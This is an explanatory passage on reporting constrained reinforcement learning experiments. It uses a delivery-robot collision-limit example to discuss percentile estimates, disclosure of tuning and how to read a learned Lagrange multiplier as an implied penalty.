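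| Bad months, at a limit of 2 | 90th percentile 4 collisions, 99th percentile 6, from 1,000 simulated months |
| Tuning | 12 step sizes with 3 seeds each, in two buildings not used for the results |
| Learned multiplier, at a limit of 2 | 120 deliveries per collision, varying between 90 and 150 late in training |

The first row lets readers choose different points according to their views on safety. At least one limit should be tight enough to reduce return a lot, and at least one loose enough to reduce it only a little. Spoor and colleagues recommend limits for their eight tasks, but their study took about 57,000 hours of processor-core time, mostly to trace full frontiers. A smaller laboratory could reasonably test three or four limits instead.

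Estimating the percentiles takes many episodes, because with only 100, the 99th percentile depends on the worst one or two. The number of episodes also matters when a test finds no violations, since 100 episodes without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of almost 3 per cent.

The tuning entry should cover every method in the comparison, including settings the researchers tried and dropped. The researchers should also define the reward and cost, and give the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely described its task thoroughly.

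The multiplier shows how a small change in the limit would affect deliveries. At 120 deliveries per collision, tightening the limit from 2 collisions a month to 1.9 would lose about 12 deliveries. The loss per collision avoided grows as the limit gets tighter, so going all the way down to 1 loses 300. If the company had previously used a hand-set penalty of 20, it would now see that its limit implies a penalty six times as large, and it could decide which of the two reflects what it wants. The multiplier can be read this way only if the limit is above zero, the multiplier has roughly settled, and the code doesn't rescale the gradients (or the multiplier is converted back to the original units). A designer who uses a fixed weight can fill in the same table, with the weight and its units in the last row.
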